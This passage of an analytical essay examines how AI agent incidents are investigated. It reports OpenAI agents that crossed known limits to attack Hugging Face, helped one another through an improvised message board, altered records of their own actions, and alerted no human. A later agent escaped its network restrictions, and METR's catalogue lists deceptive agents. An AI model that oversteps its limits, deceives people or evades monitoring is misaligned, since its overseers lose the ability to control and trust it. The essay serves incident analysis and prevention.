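Neither motive fully explains why the agents helped one another. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI suspects they had generalised from training in which it rewarded them for working together through an approved tool. It plans to train agents to be more careful with messages from unverified channels, which would be the right remedy if that suspicion is correct.

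Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. None alerted a human, and at most six appear to have considered doing so. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. A reporting channel would be an easy control to add, but these agents didn't look for one, so OpenAI would have to test whether they would use it.

### How independent was the investigation?

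Critics object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. They also point out that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Some want an arrangement closer to air accident investigation, in which the investigators decide what to examine and publish.

Wijk and colleagues concede that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also praise OpenAI for inviting them back twice and supplying more data, which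 led them to revise their findings substantially.

The report contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, including its disagreement with the company about the agents' motives, so OpenAI clearly didn't dictate the result. The limits on scope weakened the report more than the redactions, which are marked in the text, because readers can't know what the authors would have found in May's records or in the training data.

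### The decisions nobody has explained

OpenAI gives much less detail about its staff than about its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the observations in May and the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. OpenAI reports both but doesn't explain why staff responded as they did, or who decided it was safe to resume testing on 7 July.

There may be a reasonable explanation, since a hacking alert during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is going well. Dekker would want to know what the on-call staff could see on 27 June, what similar alerts had turned out to mean, and what the staff would have lost by stopping a run.

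According to the report, responders had linked the June activity to the improvised message board, and another team had seen the board in May. But OpenAI says the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response when they made the July repairs. In Leveson's terms, those leaders had a false process model, although others in the company had the information to correct it. New monitors won't solve that problem unless their findings reach whoever decides on a restart.

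OpenAI replies that its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may approve a restart. Those changes are sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether they address the cause until OpenAI explains the decisions.

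Legal risk may be one reason OpenAI did not say more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena the week the report appeared, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Forlini notes that the instructions OpenAI gave the agents were also left out, and says the company didn't respond to a question about them. Wijk and colleagues describe part of the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. The agents therefore broke a clear rule, so a clearer one might not have helped much.

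### Did it happen again in September?

On 20 September, an agent running on another internal research model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the agent was working on a search task and had already tried the built-in search tool and direct access to search engines. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the one in July. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

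The September incident counts as a much milder recurrence of the same class of incident, because in both cases an agent left its environment to get help with a task. In September, the agent used a different route, and OpenAI did not report a break-in at another company.

OpenAI detected the September incident far sooner than the July one. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents' first new access to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery. The September alert is also better evidence for the new monitoring than OpenAI's claim about July, because it concerned an incident the company didn't already know about. The response still had a serious flaw. A kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

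The changes to training had not prevented the escape. OpenAI's reward system already penalised such behaviour, which may have made escapes rarer, but one agent in a very large training run still escaped. OpenAI blocked the route at two separate layers and abandoned the run, planning a new one with more alignment training.

In October, OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its August plan had barred high-risk work from the internet but allowed some other research to fetch live pages, case by case. The new rule bans a whole class of connections, so staff no longer have to judge each one.

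OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Agents had exploited the same kinds of gap in July, but this time they were found through deliberate testing.

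## Which method should be used for which incident, and how would anyone know it worked?

OpenAI and Anthropic spent weeks investigating incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Most companies can't spend that long on every deleted file, so they need a way to decide when a quick review of missing controls is enough. The criteria and table below combine evidence from hospitals, chemical plants and AI companies, and are not an established standard.

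### When is a quick review enough?

A company should almost always begin with the quick review, because narrowing a credential today protects its data whatever the deeper explanation is. It should then decide whether to go further based on how severe the incident was, whether it was new, whether it happened after a fix, whether the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and whether anyone can rerun the model.

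Severity should include harm that only luck prevented, so a near miss can also justify a long investigation.

Novelty matters because people write lists of controls from past incidents. At Moerdijk, nobody had imagined the reaction that destroyed the plant, so no list could have covered it. A loss that looks familiar should also count as new if it happens after the agent's model has changed, since the earlier record describes a different agent.

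A repeat after a fix is the strongest reason to dig deeper. Suppose a company is 90% sure that it has fully explained an incident. If it is right, there is a 5% chance that the problem will return within a year, and if it is wrong, a 50% chance. When the problem does return, the company should be only about 47% sure of its explanation:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

Whether the agent knowingly exceeded its task affects which fixes will last, since an agent that knows it is breaking a rule may look for a way around the next control. Investigators can screen for this with little effort by searching the record for a point where the agent acknowledged a limit and then crossed it. The result isn't conclusive either way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that reasonable observers will be sceptical of claims that an agent knowingly misbehaved, so investigators will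 need a lot of evidence.

How much anyone can learn about the model's judgment depends on whether the model can be rerun. If outside services have changed since the incident, the same essay suggests that a language model could stand in for them. Someone should save the transcript and files on the first day, before the company decides how far to investigate.

| Kind of incident | Method | Reason |
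|---|---|---|
| Small possible loss, familiar cause, no earlier fix | Quick missing-control review | A longer investigation would probably cost more than it saved |
| Large possible loss, or an unfamiliar cause | Both in sequence | The quick review limits further damage while investigators look for causes |
| The same kind of incident after a fix | Both in sequence | The earlier explanation was probably incomplete |
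| The agent acknowledged a limit and crossed it | Both in sequence, with reruns | The agent may get around the next control too |
| Every listed control worked | Systemic investigation | A list of missing controls has nothing to add |
| Large possible loss, but nobody can rerun the model | Both in sequence | Investigators can still find out what staff knew, but should record the agent's reasons as uncertain |

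The deleted-volume incident calls for both methods because the possible loss was large. On the first day, the company would restrict the credential's permissions, move the backups and save the logs. Over the following weeks, investigators would interview the staff who removed the prompts and ask the developer to help rerun the agent's decision.

These criteria keep the workload manageable. Suppose a company has 40 incidents a year, and a quick review takes 4 hours and a systemic investigation 80. Using both methods on every incident would take 3,360 hours, while reviewing all 40 quickly and investigating four in depth would take 480. The company should pick one of those four at random from the incidents that looked minor, because otherwise it would never learn what its criteria overlook.

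### A precedent: the Uber test-car death

In March 2018, a car Uber was testing with its own automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, had to explain both a machine's bad decision and several missing safeguards. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the crash at four levels.

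| Level | What the NTSB found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By design, it would not brake hard merely to soften a crash | Uber made the system allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and let it brake in any emergency |
| Operator | The person in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact | Uber put a second operator back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
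| Company | Uber assessed risks poorly and rarely checked on its operators. It had removed the second operator and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking | The NTSB told Uber to finish building a safety management system |
| Regulators | Arizona did too little to oversee testing, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary | The NTSB recommended compulsory self-assessments and expert review before a state grants a permit |

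The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. The probable cause alone would mislead a reader about the accident, because all six recommendations went to Uber, regulators and an association of state vehicle agencies, and concerned how companies and governments manage the risk of testing.

None of the NTSB's six recommendations was for a specific change to the software. Uber had already made several changes, and the NTSB reasoned that a system still in development will have limitations, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This is a good argument for missing-control reviews of experimental agents. It is weaker for an agent that a company sells as ready for unsupervised work, because customers will rely on the agent's judgment.

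Uber also replayed the event, as investigators can now do with AI agents. In a simulation with newer software, the system recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is useful evidence that the changes addressed the fault, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and it covered only the accident that its engineers had just spent months studying. When Uber resumed road tests, it limited them to 25 mph, whereas the car had approached the woman at 45 mph. The road tests therefore gave little evidence of how the new software would perform at the original speed.

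The city of Tempe made a simpler change. Four signs had told pedestrians not to cross there, but decorative brickwork between the lanes looked like a path. After the crash, the city added more signs and replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on. Replacing the bricks was the stronger action because the rocks also deter people who ignore signs.

US law prevents anyone from using NTSB reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so the agency's investigators can describe a company's mistakes without helping someone sue it. Companies that write their own post-mortems don't have this legal protection.

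### What METR proposed in July 2026

The NTSB could examine Uber's software, but a modern AI model's behaviour also depends on training that outsiders rarely see. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed a way for independent researchers to investigate incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would systematically record such incidents and investigate the worst in depth.

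Some of METR's questions concern the behaviour itself:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or work with other copies of the model?
- Would it have done something worse in different circumstances?

Investigators would also ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes.

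To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data, for example to count how often similar behaviour appears there. METR would ideally add ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data and retrains the model, which could show whether that data caused the behaviour. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a company might have to use a smaller one and hope that the result carries over.

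METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. Anthropic's retraction in September is a good reason to label early findings as provisional.

The proposal goes well beyond what OpenAI allowed outside investigators to examine in August. Deep access is also risky, because a group that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Investigators could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, but then the developer can more easily control what they see.

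In The Decoder's summary, METR's questions are mostly about the model, its safeguards and its training. An investigator who answered all of them might still not know why staff let a suspicious run continue or why managers chose one version of a model over another. Adding the sixth step of CAST, which examines what each decision-maker knew, would cover those decisions too.

### What pooled cases add

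A company with one incident can't tell whether the agent's behavior was a one-off or is common. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and was deceptive to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Anyone investigating an agent that exceeded its task should therefore check its account of events against independent logs.

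The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only those it considered most interesting. Another 21 of the 44 cases came from Anthropic's system cards, the company's published reports on its models. Ranking developers by these numbers would penalise the one that disclosed the most. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

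METR grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest of the four levels covers agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest covers those that resist humans who are actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. Companies could use a scale like this to choose a method, so that an agent that defeated routine monitoring would get a systemic investigation even if it had done no damage. People should check the grades, though, because METR had Claude Opus 4.7 do part of the scoring, and seven of the cases involved that model.

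In June, METR wrote that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. The following month, agents altered some records of their own actions during the attack on Hugging Face. Post-mortems depend on the tools companies use to observe agents as much as live monitoring does, and in October METR argued that companies should protect those tools as security-critical infrastructure.

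Medicine offers some evidence that people can learn from pooled cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how the Closed Claims Project turned pooled malpractice data into best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths. It recommends that insurers build a similar shared database for AI incidents, and that the US government set up an anonymous, voluntary reporting scheme modelled on NASA's aviation scheme. If insurers also made a forensic report a condition of settling major claims, companies would have a financial reason to keep evidence.

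### What the law requires

The main European and Californian rules on AI incidents leave the choice of method to the company.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a particular kind of analysis. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that tracks AI policy, developers that sign the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis.

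Under the Code, that analysis should cover the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. A list of missing controls alone would therefore probably not be enough, but a developer could use CAST, the five whys or its own method. The timetable suits a quick review followed by a longer investigation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers may also comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

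Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Their providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence needed for reruns, but the article doesn't say how to find the causes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, so the duty may not apply to many cases yet.

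act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission also wants providers to document relevant information before anything goes wrong, because records are easily lost or overwritten. Both positions should help investigators, although the law firm doubts whether the first will hold in practice.

California's SB 53 requires much less analysis. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law does not require a root cause analysis.

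Many incidents also fall outside California's definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An agent that breaks into another company's systems may not meet it unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies serious incidents during testing and training as a problem US lawmakers have yet to solve.

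The company in the deleted-volume example would probably have no duty under any of these rules, because it did not develop the model and a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. The company would have to decide for itself how thoroughly to investigate.

### How would a company know it had learned?

The most obvious measure is whether the same class of incident happens again, but the answer depends on how the class is defined. Anthropic regards its models' attacks on real organisations as more severe than anything it had reported before, but not as a new kind of misalignment. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had already used low-level access to other programs to search for credentials. The incidents were new if the class is "attacks on outside organisations", but a recurrence if it is "reckless pursuit of a task". A company should define the class when it writes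 the post-mortem, before it knows which answer will look better.

Small counts, such as the hospital's few cases a year of objects left inside patients, are also misleading. Better reporting can raise the count while the danger falls. Counting incidents per thousand tasks at least corrects for the growing use of agents.

A company can find out sooner how many of its strong corrective actions it has completed. In hospitals, completion predicted managers' ratings much better than the type of action did. But this count doesn't show whether the actions prevented harm, and teams may start labelling weak actions as strong or complete a strong action against a minor cause. The company should check the controls again after six months, since staff can quietly undo them, as they did with the prompts.

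Testing the agent on new variants of the incident is more direct. For the deleted volume, engineers could build 100 similar situations with different credentials, files and storage systems, give 50 to the people designing the fix, and keep the other 50 hidden. If the agent then behaved safely in 48 of the known variants but only 31 of the hidden ones, the fix would be too narrow. Engineers would also need to count how many legitimate clean-ups the agent still finished, because an agent that refuses every task will pass any safety test.

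For a single company, this is the most useful measure, because the company doesn't have to wait for another loss to use it. Its main weakness is that the agent may recognise that it is being tested, as Anthropic's newer models sometimes did when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident. The variants are also limited to what their designers can imagine, so people from another team or an outside group should write some of them.

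Changes outside the affected team can show that a lesson has spread. For example, Anthropic based a new test of its own models partly on OpenAI's incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Such changes can reach many customers at once, because three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But a count of changes may include some that teams had already planned, and an ineffective fix can spread as easily as a good one. A company should therefore ask each team to show what it changed and to test the result on its own variants.

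### A study that could compare the methods

Studies comparing accident analysis methods have usually compared only the analysts' reports. With AI agents, researchers could also carry out the recommendations and run the agent again.

To compare the methods, researchers might start with 24 real incidents for which the model, transcript and files are still available. For each incident, they would give the same evidence to four teams of similar skill, assigned at random. One team would use a missing-control review, one would use CAST, one would use both in sequence, and one would work without a prescribed method. The last team is important because good engineers may find the same fixes unaided. Each team would have 40 hours and could recommend changes up to a fixed cost.

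Other engineers would apply each set of recommendations to a separate copy of the system, without knowing which method had produced it. The researchers would run the agent on hidden variants of the incident and record how often it caused harm and how often it finished its task. They would need several variants in which the agent took a different route to a similar harm, because almost any method can prevent an exact repeat.

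The number of incidents limits the precision more than the number of reruns. Suppose the difference in harm rates between two methods varies from incident to incident with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 24 incidents, the standard error of the average difference is

20 / √24 ≈ 4.1 points

so the study could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, but could easily miss one of 5. The analysis would take 3,840 hours of work, or about two years for one person, before anyone built a single variant.

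Giving every team equal time would make the comparison fair, but it would remove the checklist's main advantage, which is speed. The researchers should therefore add a team that gets only four hours for its missing-control review. If that team's fixes prevented three-quarters as much harm as the CAST team's, most companies would be right to use the quick review for ordinary incidents. If its fixes worked on exact repeats but failed on the hidden variants, companies would need to investigate more incidents in depth.

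The experiment would favour fixes that engineers can apply in a copy of the system. It would miss much of the value of recommendations such as telling managers when staff remove a safety measure, because these may take months to matter. To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomly assign methods to companies, or to teams within a large company, and follow those groups for a year or more. They would also need to record every change of model, since a new model could change the number of incidents more than any method of investigation would.
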